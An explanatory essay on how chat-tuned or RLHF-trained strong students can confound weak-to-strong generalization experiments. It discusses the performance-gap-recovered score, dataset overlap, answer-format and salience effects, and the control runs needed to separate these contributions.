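# Instruction-tuned and RLHF-trained students as confounds in weak-to-strong experiments

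## What does a weak-to-strong experiment measure?

In a weak-to-strong experiment, researchers train a capable AI model on answers from a less capable one, mistakes included, and then check how well the capable model does the task. The less capable model is the weak supervisor, its answers are the weak labels, and the model that learns from them is the strong student. The student is often more accurate than its supervisor. Researchers usually attribute the extra accuracy to elicitation, which means getting a model to use an ability it already has rather than teaching it a new one.

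Weak-to-strong experiments grew out of a worry that people may not be able to supervise future models reliably. Companies train assistants such as ChatGPT partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's answers and training reinforces the ones they rate highly. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), a paper from OpenAI, gives the example of a future model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Human reviewers could not reliably judge whether the code did what the user wanted or was safe to run, so their feedback would contain many errors. In 2023 nobody could test directly whether a model trained on that feedback would learn the errors or what the reviewers intended, because no model that capable existed.

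Burns and colleagues therefore used a small model in place of the human and a large model in place of the superhuman one. Such experiments need no human participants and work with any pair of models on any task. More importantly, the researchers have the correct answers, so they can measure exactly how well the student does, which they could not do on a task beyond human judgement. The analogy is imperfect, however. A small model's mistakes may differ in kind from a person's, and future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, so they may copy human errors more easily than today's large models copy the errors of small ones.

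### Three training runs and one score

For their language tasks, Burns and colleagues took 22 public datasets on ethics, commonsense reasoning, sentiment and similar subjects, and converted each into yes-or-no questions. For instance, they split a multiple-choice science question into several items, each with one candidate answer that the model had to mark as right or wrong. They balanced the two classes so that guessing scores 50%. They then ran three rounds of fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model.

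1. They fine-tuned a small model on half of the data with correct labels. This is the weak supervisor, and its accuracy on test questions is the weak performance. The supervisor then predicted answers for the other half, and those predictions became the weak labels.
2. They fine-tuned a large model on the weak labels. This is the strong student, and its accuracy, measured against the correct answers, is the weak-to-strong performance.
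3. They fine-tuned the same large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, which should correspond to "everything the strong model knows" about the task.

The score that summarises the three runs is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong performance} - \text{weak performance}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak performance}}$$

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 65% of the test questions right and the strong ceiling is 85%. A student that reaches 75% has closed 10 points of the 20-point gap, so its PGR is 0.5. PGR is 0 if the student matches its supervisor, 1 if it matches the ceiling, and negative if it falls below its supervisor.

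It is not obvious that PGR should ever be positive. Training pushes the student to match the weak labels, including their errors, and Burns and colleagues would expect a student with unlimited data to imitate its supervisor perfectly, giving a PGR of zero. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) illustrates the puzzle with a student that starts at 60% accuracy, learns from a supervisor with 70%, and ends at 75%. The hopeful explanation is that a large model has already formed good internal representations of the task during its earlier training. The weak labels then need only indicate which task the researchers have in mind, and the student can perform it using what it already knows. Model size seems to matter too. In the OpenAI experiments, larger students agreed with their supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller students did, although the training pushed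 both towards agreement.

### The results of 2023

The models came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. When Burns and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a model at roughly the level of GPT-2, the student typically recovered about half of the performance gap on the language tasks. In other pairings, the recovered share could be little more than 20% with very weak supervisors and much larger students, but it was often above 50% for the largest students.

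A change to the training objective did much better. The confidence loss, as the paper calls it, gives the student two targets at once:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(\text{student},\ \text{weak label}) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(\text{student},\ \text{student's own hardened guess})$$

CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as a prediction moves away from its target. The hardened guess is the student's current prediction turned into a flat yes or no. The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. This lets the student keep its own answer when it disagrees with the weak label. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the announcement that accompanied the paper, places the resulting model somewhere between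 GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The best-known number in this literature therefore comes from a method that, for most of training, gives the student's own guess three times the weight of the weak label, so the result depends heavily on what the student brings into the experiment.

Results were worse on the other two kinds of task. On chess puzzles, the PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. On reward modelling, where a model must predict which of two chatbot answers a person preferred, plain fine-tuning usually recovered roughly 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This task is closest to the original worry because RLHF depends on such predictions. Burns and colleagues concluded that simple RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

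The models in these experiments are now several generations old, but researchers still use the method. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) calls the phenomenon a "workhorse" for studying how flawed supervision can bring out useful behaviour, and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the same three training runs and formula.

### Base models and chat models

Every model in the original experiments was a base model, one trained only to predict text. This first stage of training is called pretraining, so "GPT-4" in these results means the pretrained model, not the assistant that the public knew by that name.

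A base model continues whatever text it receives. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base gave the right name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which was fully trained as an assistant, gave the name in one sentence and the dates of his two terms in another, then stopped. Both models had the fact, but only Tülu 3 gave it in a form that a user or a marking script could easily use.

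Two kinds of further training account for most of this difference. Instruction tuning is supervised training on requests paired with carefully written answers. The model still predicts the next piece of text, but because the data consist only of such pairs, it learns to answer requests. Preference training works on whole answers. In RLHF, its best-known form, people compare answers to the same request, a reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant towards answers that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that human raters preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a 1.3-billion-parameter model with both kinds of training, to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which had neither. A chat-tuned student is a strong student that has had instruction tuning, preference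 training or both before the experiment begins.

Researchers can also get a model to do a task without training it. In zero-shot prompting, they describe the task and ask the model to do it. For the science questions, Burns and colleagues wrote a prompt that introduced a question followed by an answer and told the model to respond with 1 if the answer was correct and 0 otherwise. In few-shot prompting, researchers also put a handful of labelled examples in the prompt, and Burns and colleagues used five. Neither technique changes the model's weights, so both give an idea of what a model can do before it has learned anything from a weak supervisor.

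Burns and colleagues used base models as students in 2023, which fits their plan for aligning a superhuman model. The plan assumes that the model comes straight from pretraining, very capable but without long-term goals of its own, and that weak supervision then makes it useful and safe. Later researchers have run the experiment with both base and chat-tuned students, and have often reported the same score for both.

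### Where the credit goes

A student's earlier chat training may already have produced the improvement that a weak-to-strong experiment attributes to the weak labels. Burns and colleagues hoped that weak labels would elicit what a strong model already knows. Nearly two years before, OpenAI had described the training of InstructGPT in similar terms, as a process that "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had but that were hard to elicit through prompting alone. OpenAI reasoned that this training could teach the model little that was new because it used less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining. On this account, chat training and weak supervision both elicit existing capabilities. If chat training has already elicited them, weak supervision can look successful even when the weak labels contribute very little.

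In the earlier example, the supervisor scores 65%, the ceiling is 85% and the student ends at 75%, so the PGR is 0.5. Suppose the student is a base model that scored 52% when prompted before training, hardly better than guessing. Training on weak labels raised its score to 75%, and it is fair to credit the labels with much of that gain. A chat-tuned student that scored 75% both before and after training on the weak labels would also have a PGR of 0.5. The formula does not include the student's score before training, so it cannot distinguish the two cases. The three standard runs do not require that score, though some researchers report it. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025), for example, compares the student on its own with the versions trained with weak supervision.

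This is a confound, a second cause that can produce the same result as the one under study. The original paper gives some direct evidence for it. Before training a student on weak preference labels, Burns and colleagues sometimes gave it an extra round of text prediction on conversations between users and an assistant. The round included the answers that people had ranked worst and left out the rankings, so the student got no explicit information about which answers were better. PGR still rose by approximately 10–20%, even though the strong ceiling had received the same extra round. Burns and colleagues attribute the gain to salience, which is how readily a model picks out a concept as the one a task is about. Reading many assistant conversations presumably makes the quality of an assistant's answer a more prominent concept. The extra round falls well short of full chat training, and because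 some of the answers came from people or from stronger models, the student may also have gained a little competence from them. Still, the experiment shows that a student's earlier training can change the score when the weak supervisor stays the same.

Recent chat models may well enter a weak-to-strong experiment with skills that their base models never had, as well as old skills made easier to reach. Lambert largely accepts the view that post-training draws out abilities a model already has, but thinks it probably holds only for lighter post-training. Developers now use much more computation for post-training, a good part of it for reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. He estimates that post-training took about 5% of the total computation for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, and expects the share to keep growing across the field.

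Base students have also had help before the experiment. Burns and colleagues call this problem pretraining leakage, meaning that the pretraining text contains human-level answers to the tasks later used as tests. They think it highly likely that simple science questions like those in one of their datasets appeared in GPT-4's pretraining data in some form. With correct labels, their largest base models could also do many of the language tasks about as well from a five-example prompt as after fine-tuning. Using a base student rules out assistant training as a possible cause of the result, but not what the model learned from human writing.

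## How does earlier chat training get into the result?

Chat training can affect a weak-to-strong result in at least four ways. It may have included correct labels for the experiment's datasets. It may have already taught the student the answer format, or made the tested concept more salient by training the student on it. It may also make the student's answers harder to change than a base model's, so that wrong labels change fewer of them. Controlled experiments support the format and salience effects, though not with a chat-tuned student learning from weak labels. For exposure to correct labels and resistance to wrong ones, the link between chat training and a higher score is mostly inferred.

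### Correct labels from the same datasets

Instruction tuning needs many requests with good answers, and public test datasets are a convenient source. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter base model on items from 62 public datasets, with their correct answers, to make a model called FLAN. They wrote ten templates per dataset to turn the items into instructions, and used at most 30,000 examples from any one dataset.

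Burns and colleagues took their language tasks from the same pool of public datasets. At least six of their 22 datasets are also in FLAN, and for some tasks they reused FLAN's preparation of the data. A seventh is in *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022), a much larger collection of 1,616 tasks with written instructions.

| Dataset in the 2023 experiments | What it tests | Where it also occurs |
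|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Whether one text follows from another | FLAN and Super-NaturalInstructions |
| MultiRC | Reading comprehension | FLAN and Super-NaturalInstructions |
| BoolQ | Reading comprehension | FLAN |
| OpenBookQA | Reading comprehension, in FLAN's grouping | FLAN |
| HellaSwag | Commonsense reasoning | FLAN |
| PIQA | Commonsense reasoning about the physical world | FLAN |
| MCTACO | Commonsense reasoning about time | Super-NaturalInstructions |

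Seven is a minimum, since Wang and colleagues name only their 154 evaluation tasks in print. However, their tasks from MCTACO and MultiRC concern whether a question is answerable rather than whether a candidate answer is right, so a student trained on them would know the material without having seen the labels that matter in a weak-to-strong experiment. The ANLI tasks are closer to the original dataset because both concern entailment.

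Both teams kept their evaluation tasks out of training. Wei and colleagues sorted their datasets into twelve groups by type of task and, to test FLAN on one group, used a version that had not trained on it. Wang and colleagues also dropped every training task that shared a source dataset with an evaluation task. Neither precaution helps someone who later uses an instruction-tuned model as a strong student. The version of FLAN trained without entailment tasks had still trained on BoolQ, HellaSwag and PIQA with correct labels. A company that only wants a good assistant has little reason to hold out any tasks.

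The strong ceiling comes from fine-tuning the strong model on correct labels, so a student whose instruction tuning included BoolQ has already had a version of that training. When researchers then train it on weak labels for BoolQ, it starts near the ceiling and will stay there unless the weak labels do much damage. This can happen even if the student has never seen the test questions, because the ceiling run doesn't use them either. If the instruction data did include test questions, memorised answers could raise the score further.

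The datasets overlap, but these studies don't show how much the overlap affects PGR, because none of them compared students with and without the shared datasets in a weak-to-strong experiment. The 2023 results come from base students, so a separate round of instruction tuning cannot explain them. The overlap is a risk for anyone who reuses the same datasets with a chat-tuned student.

Train-test overlap is also hard to check. *Position* (2025), a conference paper calling on developers to report it, argues that nobody can interpret a test score correctly without knowing how much of the test data the model trained on. If a student's developer has not published its post-training data, an experimenter can only guess which of the 22 datasets are safe to use.

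### A familiar answer format

A student may know the answer to a question and still get it wrong because of how it has to respond. Suppose a marking script compares the probabilities that a model gives to "yes" and "no". A model that spreads its probability over the many ways of saying yes may give "yes" itself a lower probability than "no". Wei and colleagues dealt with this by adding a list of the permitted answers to the classification tasks, so FLAN learned to choose from a list.

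Super-NaturalInstructions is stricter still about answer format. One of its tasks has the model fill a blank with one of two names by answering "A" or "B". The task's examples of wrong answers include "(A)", which is wrong only because of the brackets. Another task gives two sentences and requires "1" if the first entails the second and "0" if it does not. Burns and colleagues used almost the same form to ask their prompted models whether a candidate answer was correct. A student trained on thousands of such examples has already learned to answer yes-or-no questions before the weak supervisor labels anything.

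The benefit carries over to types of task that the model was not fine-tuned on. On these, FLAN beat its own base model on most datasets, and it beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 when neither model had examples in the prompt. Performance on unseen tasks was substantially worse when Wei and colleagues left the instructions out of the fine-tuning data or replaced them with the name of the task and dataset, so FLAN's advantage did not come only from practice on many tasks.

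The advantage was much smaller where the task already looked like ordinary text. On seven commonsense and pronoun-resolution tasks, phrased as sentences to finish, FLAN beat its base model on only three. A base model is already trained to continue text, so instructions add little. The weak-to-strong experiments of 2023 turn tasks into yes-or-no questions, even HellaSwag, which usually tests how well a model picks the continuation of a text. The conversion probably moves tasks from a format that suits base models to one that suits chat-tuned models.

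This kind of judgement may be particularly hard for base models to learn. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracks when facts become available in different question formats during pretraining. Sentence completion began to work at 70,000 training steps, open questions at 85,000 and multiple choice at 99,000. Verification came far later, in the third stage of pretraining. Even for verification, about a third of the facts tested were not available by the time the researchers expected. These results concern pretraining, not chat training, but they suggest that knowing a fact and being able to judge a statement of it are partly separate abilities.

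Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much practice of this kind can distort a comparison between models. By training on the test task they mean any use of knowledge about the test during training, such as adding question-and-answer templates to the data. This differs from contamination, where the test questions themselves get into the training data. They took 56 base models and compared those from before November 2023 with those from after it, because developers' reports had begun to mention such practices around that time. Their model of the scores is

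$$A = \alpha \max(0,\ \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon$$

where A is accuracy, C is pretraining compute, r is the accuracy of random guessing and c_e marks the amount of compute at which scores begin to rise above it. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, α is the rate of improvement with compute, and ε is noise. The number of interest is θ, the average lead of the newer models at equal compute.

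Newer models led older ones by about 7 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and by 19 on GSM8K, a test of mathematical reasoning. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same task-relevant data, which for MMLU was about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice tests. The lead almost disappeared on both tests. Older models often rose from chance level by ten points or more, whereas newer ones gained comparatively little, presumably because they had already trained on similar data.

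The best evidence that format was responsible for the newer models' lead on MMLU comes from two other tests, HellaSwag and ARC, a set of grade-school questions. Researchers usually score these tests by checking which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Older and newer models did about equally well this way. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues instead listed the options and asked the model to pick one, the newer models pulled ahead by roughly as much as on MMLU. Scoring MMLU by the probability of the continuation removed their lead. The questions were the same in both forms, so memorised answers are an unlikely explanation. The newer models were better at multiple choice but did not necessarily know more.

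The researchers also produced the effect on purpose. Fine-tuning the older models on task data gave them an advantage over their unmodified versions similar to the one the newer models had, and further fine-tuning both groups removed it. This result and the change of format make task practice the best demonstrated of the four effects discussed here. The main comparison used base models, some of which had instruction data in their pretraining mix, but the researchers report that the findings held up well in another 36 instruction-tuned and chat models.

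In a weak-to-strong experiment, training on weak labels is itself practice at the task, and even randomly assigned labels might teach the format. A base student could therefore catch up with a chat-tuned one during the experiment, as the older models did. Chat training would then have little effect on the final accuracy but a large effect on where it came from, because the base student would learn the format from the weak labels and the chat-tuned student would already know it. If the weak labels were too few or too noisy to teach the format properly, the chat-tuned student would finish ahead. This second outcome seems quite possible, because Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues needed a lot of data for the older models to catch up, and none of it came from a weak supervisor.

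Some experimental set-ups reduce the advantage of earlier chat training. When Burns and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a language task, they replaced its output layer with one that has only two outputs, so a base student could not be marked wrong for rambling or for writing "(A)" instead of "A". But they initialized the two outputs with the weights of the tokens "0" and "1". A student that had already learned to write "1" for yes and "0" for no would probably start with each output matched to the correct meaning, while a base student might have to learn this from the weak labels. Format should matter more in experiments where the student writes its answer as text.

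The size of the student may matter as well. Wei and colleagues found that instruction tuning improved performance on unseen tasks for models of 68 and 137 billion parameters but worsened it for models of 8 billion and below. They suggest that learning some 40 tasks may use up a small model's capacity. This result is probably not general, though if it were, chat training could be a handicap for many of the openly available students. A year later, Wang and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter model on their larger collection of tasks. On 119 unseen English tasks, it outscored the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT by 9.9 points on a measure of overlap with the reference answers.

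### A concept the student has already learned

Preference training teaches a model which answers people like. Reward modelling, when used as a test, involves nearly the same task. The student sees a conversation and two possible replies, and predicts which one a person preferred. A student that has had preference training is therefore tested on a concept its developers have already put a lot of work into teaching it. For example, Meta used nearly 30,000 written demonstrations and about 3 million preference judgements for the chat versions of Llama 2, released in 2023.

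In the worst case, information from the test labels could reach the student before the experiment begins. For their reward-modelling task, Burns and colleagues used a mixture of datasets that had trained the reward models for ChatGPT. If someone repeated the experiment with ChatGPT as the student, it would have to predict the same human comparisons that had trained its reward model. Even if ChatGPT had never been trained on the labels directly, it would have picked up information from them through the reward model's scores, which shaped its answers. The original experiment avoids this because its students are base models.

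RLHF trains a model to write good answers, and this may also help it judge answers, even if judging is a different skill. Burns and colleagues found some evidence for this when they gave the student an extra round of text prediction before training it on the weak labels. The extra round was practice in writing, but it raised PGR on reward modelling, which is a judging task, by about 10 to 20 points.

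The researchers cite a precedent for the idea, in which a language model trained on unlabelled online reviews developed a clear internal representation of sentiment. It is also standard practice to start a reward model from a model already trained on demonstrations of good behaviour. The extra round of training imitates this with the replies already in the comparison data. This is the evidence on salience that comes closest to the case of a chat-tuned student, and the gain held even when the ceiling model also got the extra training.

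Plain fine-tuning usually recovered only about 10% of the gap in reward modelling. With the extra round, and with training stopped at the best moment according to the correct labels, PGR reached roughly 30 to 40%, which is competitive with the results for language tasks and chess. The researchers themselves call stopping this way cheating, since nobody would have the correct labels in a real application. But it typically added only about 5 points, so most of the improvement came from the extra round.

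The main weakness is that replies from people or stronger models may have made the student a little more capable. Burns and colleagues suggest collecting replies only from weaker models, but leave this for later work. Until someone does that, it is unclear how much of the 10 to 20 points came from making the concept more salient and how much from making the student somewhat more capable. This matters less for a chat-tuned student, because real chat training also uses answers written by people and would bring both benefits. It would also teach the student which answers people prefer, which the extra round deliberately left out. Full preference training could therefore well have a larger effect, but the experiment cannot confirm it.

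In the same paper, Burns and colleagues trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to pick out the correct answers to a subset of the language tasks. On the base model, a probe trained on correct labels reached 72% accuracy. When they first fine-tuned the model on weak labels and then trained the probe on correct ones, it reached 78%, close to the 82% from full fine-tuning on correct labels. Fine-tuning on flawed labels had made the correct answers more salient, in the sense that a simple classifier could read them more easily from the activations. People's preference judgements also contain errors, and training on them may well make the concept of a helpful answer more salient too.

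Something similar could happen outside reward modelling. Four of the 22 language datasets come from ETHICS, a collection of moral judgements about justice, duty, virtue and utility. A student trained to refuse harmful requests, as assistants commonly are, has had practice in moral judgement that a base model lacks. This practice might help on ETHICS, but that is a guess.

### Firmer answers of the student's own

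Training on a wrong label pushes the student towards its supervisor's mistake. How soon the student gives way depends partly on how sure it was to begin with. Take a yes-or-no question with a wrong label, and let p be the probability that the student gives to the correct answer. The log-odds z show how far it leans towards that answer, and L is the cross-entropy penalty for disagreeing with the label:

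$$z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad L = -\ln(1-p), \qquad \frac{dL}{dz} = p$$

The student changes its answer when z falls below zero, and the derivative measures how strongly training pushes z down. A student with p = 0.55 starts at z = 0.2, and one with p = 0.99 starts at z = 4.6. For the more confident student, z must fall about 23 times as far, but the initial push is less than twice as strong. Firm answers should therefore generally take longer to overturn, although real training is messier because all the questions share the same weights and Burns and colleagues use the supervisor's probabilities as labels instead of a flat yes or no.

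The confidence loss is designed to make a student more confident in its own answers, and students trained with it copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. If chat training also makes a student more confident, a weak-to-strong run without this loss might get some of the same benefit. But confidence only helps when the student's answers are good. On datasets where larger models do worse even with correct labels, the confidence loss could fail to help or lower accuracy.

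The evidence that instruction tuning makes answers firmer comes from prompting experiments. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) put labelled examples in the prompt and flipped the labels, so that a positive review was labelled negative. A model will flip its own answers if it learns from these examples rather than relying on prior knowledge. Small models largely ignored the flipped labels, while large ones could follow them. Instruction tuning improved the models' ability to learn from the examples, but it increased their reliance on prior knowledge more.

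Those results may not carry over to weak-to-strong experiments. A prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged, while fine-tuning changes them over thousands of examples. Flipped labels are also always wrong, whereas weak labels are mostly right and their errors depend on the question. In the 2023 experiments, training did erode the student's own knowledge. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point would have given a PGR 15 points higher than training to the end. A student with firmer answers might keep its knowledge for longer and finish with a better score from the same labels.

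A chat-tuned student might also do worse, because instruction tuning also improved the ability to learn from examples, and a student that learns quickly from labels could pick up the supervisor's systematic errors sooner. To find out which tendency is stronger, one could train a base model and its chat-tuned version on the same weak labels and count how many of the supervisor's mistakes each one copies.

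## How can the standard score mislead when the student is chat-tuned?

PGR leaves out the student's score before training. Two students can therefore have the same PGR even though the weak labels helped one a lot and slightly harmed the other.

### Two students with the same score

In an invented example, a weak supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right and the strong ceiling is 90%. A chat-tuned student scores 78% after training on the weak labels, which closes 18 points of the 30-point gap and gives a PGR of 0.6. If the same model had scored 80% when researchers asked it the questions before this training, its PGR would already have been 0.67. Training on the weak labels would then have lowered its score by 2 points, even though a PGR of 0.6 looks like a success.

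Suppose a base student with the same supervisor and ceiling also ends at 78%, so its PGR is also 0.6. Before training, it scored 52% with a zero-shot prompt and 70% with a few-shot prompt that contained random labels. Random labels carry no information about which answers are right, so the student must have gained those 18 points from something else in the examples, mainly the answer format. Of the 26 points it gained, only the last 8 came from what the weak labels got right.

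A little algebra shows where the two cases differ. Let w be the weak supervisor's score, p the student's score when prompted before training, s its score after training on weak labels, and c the strong ceiling. Then

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{s-w}{c-w} = \frac{p-w}{c-w} + \frac{s-p}{c-w}$$

The first term on the right is fixed before the experiment begins, so only the second depends on the training. For the chat-tuned student, the terms are 0.67 and −0.07. For the base student, they are −0.27 and 0.87, and random labels alone would account for 0.60 of that 0.87. The score can therefore hide the effect of the weak labels, including any harm, when the student is chat-tuned. Using a base student can make correct labels seem necessary to teach a format that random labels would have taught just as well.

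The split between 18 and 8 points is crude. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues point out in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that examples with random labels also make the concept behind the task more salient, so the 18 points probably come partly from recognizing the task, not only its format. The example also compares a prompt with a fine-tuning run, so fine-tuning on random labels would be a stricter control.

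Something like the chat-tuned case has happened in an experiment with base models. Burns and colleagues compared their chess students with the same models before weak-to-strong training and found that students of much weaker supervisors sometimes did worse than a zero-shot prompt. The pretraining data included chess games in the notation that the puzzles used, so these models were already practised at the task, much as a chat-tuned model is practised at answering questions. From the near-zero PGR with the smallest supervisors, a reader could infer only that the students had learned to match their supervisors, not that some of them had played better before the training.

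PGR does show whether someone who has only a weak supervisor can end up with a model better than that supervisor, as happens with both students in the invented example. But it does not measure how much the weak labels contributed.

### Starting from the student's own score

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, use a score with a different floor. They wanted to know whether a model can learn to answer hard questions, such as college-level science, from correctly labelled easy ones. Their score is the supervision gap recovered (SGR):

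$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Unsupervised}}$$

All three terms are scores of the same model on the same hard test questions. "Easy" and "Hard" refer to the data it learned from, and "Unsupervised" is its score with a zero-shot prompt. SGR is 100% if training on easy data works as well as training on hard data, and 0% if it works no better than the zero-shot prompt. Hase and colleagues rejected a weaker model's score as the floor because, in their experiments, the unsupervised stronger model did much better than a supervised weaker model. Their main model was Llama-2-70b, a base model, so even a student without chat training can outperform its intended supervisor before it receives any supervision.

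For a weak-to-strong experiment, the natural equivalent is (s − p)/(c − p). The table applies this formula to the two invented students, and also shows the results if the floor is the score with random labels. The table assumes that random labels leave the chat-tuned student at 80%, since it can already follow the format.

| Floor | Chat-tuned student | Base student |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor (standard PGR) | 18/30 = 0.60 | 18/30 = 0.60 |
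| Student with a zero-shot prompt (SGR) | −2/10 = −0.20 | 26/38 = 0.68 |
| Student with random labels | −2/10 = −0.20 | 8/20 = 0.40 |

SGR corrects the chat-tuned case, where the negative score shows that the training did harm, but it doesn't correct the base case. The base student's SGR is even higher than its PGR, because SGR uses a lower floor and still counts learning the format as a gain from the weak labels.

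A zero-shot prompt can badly understate what a base model can do. In the experiments of Hase and colleagues, Llama-2-70b solved 4.8% of GSM8K problems with a zero-shot prompt and 56.2% with eight worked examples. Eight examples can hardly have taught it arithmetic. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) also reports poor zero-shot results for Llama-2-70b on mathematics, and interprets them as a sign that the model's capabilities were not fully realised before weak supervision. That is probably right, but it leaves open whether the model needed informative labels or just a few examples of what an answer looks like. Shrivastava and colleagues used the untrained model as their floor and random labels as a separate comparison. Random labels alone closed more than half of the gap on their main datasets.

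The wording of the prompt also affects the score. On a dataset that asks whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post, Shrivastava and colleagues measured a zero-shot accuracy of about 75% and a ceiling of about 78%, whereas the team whose method they were examining had reported about 65% and 80%. They are not sure why, but suspect that differences in prompt format were partly responsible. The gap is 3 points in the first set of measurements and 15 in the second, so a method that reached 77% would have recovered two-thirds of the first gap and four-fifths of the second. A researcher who wants the training to look as effective as possible therefore has an incentive not to optimise the prompt. In a weak-to-strong study on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic instead gave the zero-shot baseline a highly optimised prompt that it had already used for its own base models.

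### A ceiling that moves

Chat training can raise the student's ceiling as well as its starting point, as the extra round of text prediction did in Burns and colleagues' reward-modelling experiments. The ceiling for a chat-tuned student should therefore come from the chat-tuned model, not its base version.

This makes each PGR fair for its own student, but two PGRs may then be fractions of different gaps. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that chat training raises the ceiling from 90% to 96%. A chat-tuned student that ends at 80% then has a PGR of 0.56, while a base student that ends at 78% has a higher PGR, 0.6, despite performing worse.

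The ceiling also depends on how researchers train the model on correct labels. Hase and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-70b on 160 questions from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no trivia questions. The model reached 66.4% when it learned from the answers alone and 75.1% when it also learned from written reasoning. Its zero-shot score was 62.4%, so the gap is 4 points with the first ceiling and almost 13 with the second.

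The number of training labels also affects the score. In fine-tuning experiments by Shrivastava and colleagues, a method that used no outside labels recovered 91–99% of the gap between the untrained model and the ceiling with about 2,000 training examples. With about 30,000, the ceiling rose by roughly 10 points and the methods they tested did not keep up. They suggest that larger runs teach the model something new, so the ceiling no longer measures only what the model already knew. A small run may instead set the ceiling too low for a chat-tuned student, which could have seen far more correct labels in its earlier training than the run supplies. The ceiling might then be barely above the student's prompted score, or even below it.

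### A gap that is too small

PGR divides by the gap between the weak supervisor's accuracy and the ceiling, so when that gap is small, a modest change in accuracy becomes a large change in PGR. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained base students on GSM8K solutions written by smaller chat-tuned models, then tried to improve the results by filtering out doubtful solutions and having the partly trained student answer the discarded questions. With Llama 3 models, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 81.5% and PGR from 7% to 120%. With DeepSeek models, accuracy rose more, from 62.4% to 72.9%, but PGR rose only from 51% to 90%.

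The published scores imply a gap of about 5.6 points for Llama 3 and about 27 for DeepSeek. One point of accuracy therefore changes PGR by about 18 points for Llama 3 and by fewer than 4 for DeepSeek. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of about 1.1 points. In the Llama 3 experiment, that alone amounts to about 20 points of PGR, before allowing for error in the other two scores. The improvement in accuracy still looks real. But a PGR above 100% means that the student beat its ceiling, so training on correct labels evidently did not bring out everything the model could do.

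The supervisors' chat training probably helped make the Llama 3 gap so small, because a better supervisor leaves less of a gap to recover. Shi and colleagues used ready-made instruct models as supervisors, and they note that a small instruct model may outperform a much larger base model that hasn't been fine-tuned.

In extreme cases, the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling disappears or changes sign. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, repeated the 2023 experiments with a small Qwen model as supervisor and Llama 3 8B as student. It excluded four of its 25 datasets because the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model were all nearly perfect on them. If the supervisor does better than the ceiling, a student that does worse than both can get a high PGR. For example, with a supervisor at 80%, a ceiling of 78% and a student at 76%, PGR is 2. *Improving Weak-to-Strong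 Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats the score as invalid in such cases.

SGR is likely to make this problem worse for chat-tuned students. In the invented example, the chat-tuned student's prompted score is 10 points below the ceiling and its supervisor's score is 30 points below, so a one-point change in accuracy moves SGR three times as much as PGR. SGR becomes less stable the better the student is before training. Even with a base model, Hase and colleagues obtained an SGR of 0.72 ± 0.93 on 427 hard StrategyQA questions, a 95% interval from below zero to well above one. On all 2,290 questions, SGR was 0.87 ± 0.32.

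### Which comparison runs are needed?

Reporting the accuracy of every run and the differences between runs is safer than relying on a single ratio. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) provides a useful example. It compares a zero-shot prompt with few-shot prompts that contain random labels, the model's own earlier predictions, or correct labels. Its experiments use base models and have no weak supervisor, so a weak-to-strong study would need to add a run with weak labels.

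The table lists the minimum needed to separate the contributions. The runs with random, weak and correct labels should use the same questions, number of examples and training method, so that only the labels differ. The weak supervisor's own score is also needed to tell whether the student has surpassed it.

| Run | Subtract | What the difference isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-tuned student, zero-shot | Its base version, zero-shot | What earlier chat training adds when researchers simply ask |
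| Student with random labels | Same student, zero-shot | The answer format and recognition of the task |
| Student with weak labels | Same student with random labels | The information in the weak labels, net of the harm from their errors |
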